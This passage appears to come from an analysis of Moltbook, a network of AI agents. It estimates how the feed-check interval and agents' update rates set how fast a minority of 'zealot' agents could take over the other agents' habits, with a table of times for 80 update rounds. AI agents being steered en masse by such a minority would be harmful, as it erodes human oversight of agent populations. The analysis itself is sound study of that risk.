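| 1 minute | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 40 hours |
| 4 hours | 13 days |
| 1 day | 80 days |

Moltbook's change in the interval between feed checks from four hours to 30 minutes could therefore have made any takeover eight times faster with the same number of zealots. But agents may not update their habits every time they check the feed. If an agent reconsiders its habits at only one check in ten, 80 rounds of updates at the 30-minute interval take nearly 17 days.

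The update rate also affects how much we can conclude from not seeing a takeover. Forty days of observation cover 1,920 rounds if agents update every half hour, but only 40 if they update once a day, which is too few for the example in the table. On Moltbook, most accounts wouldn't have stayed long enough even with half-hourly updates. The example's 80 rounds would take 40 hours, and only 23.6% of the accounts that Price and colleagues followed were active for at least 24 hours.
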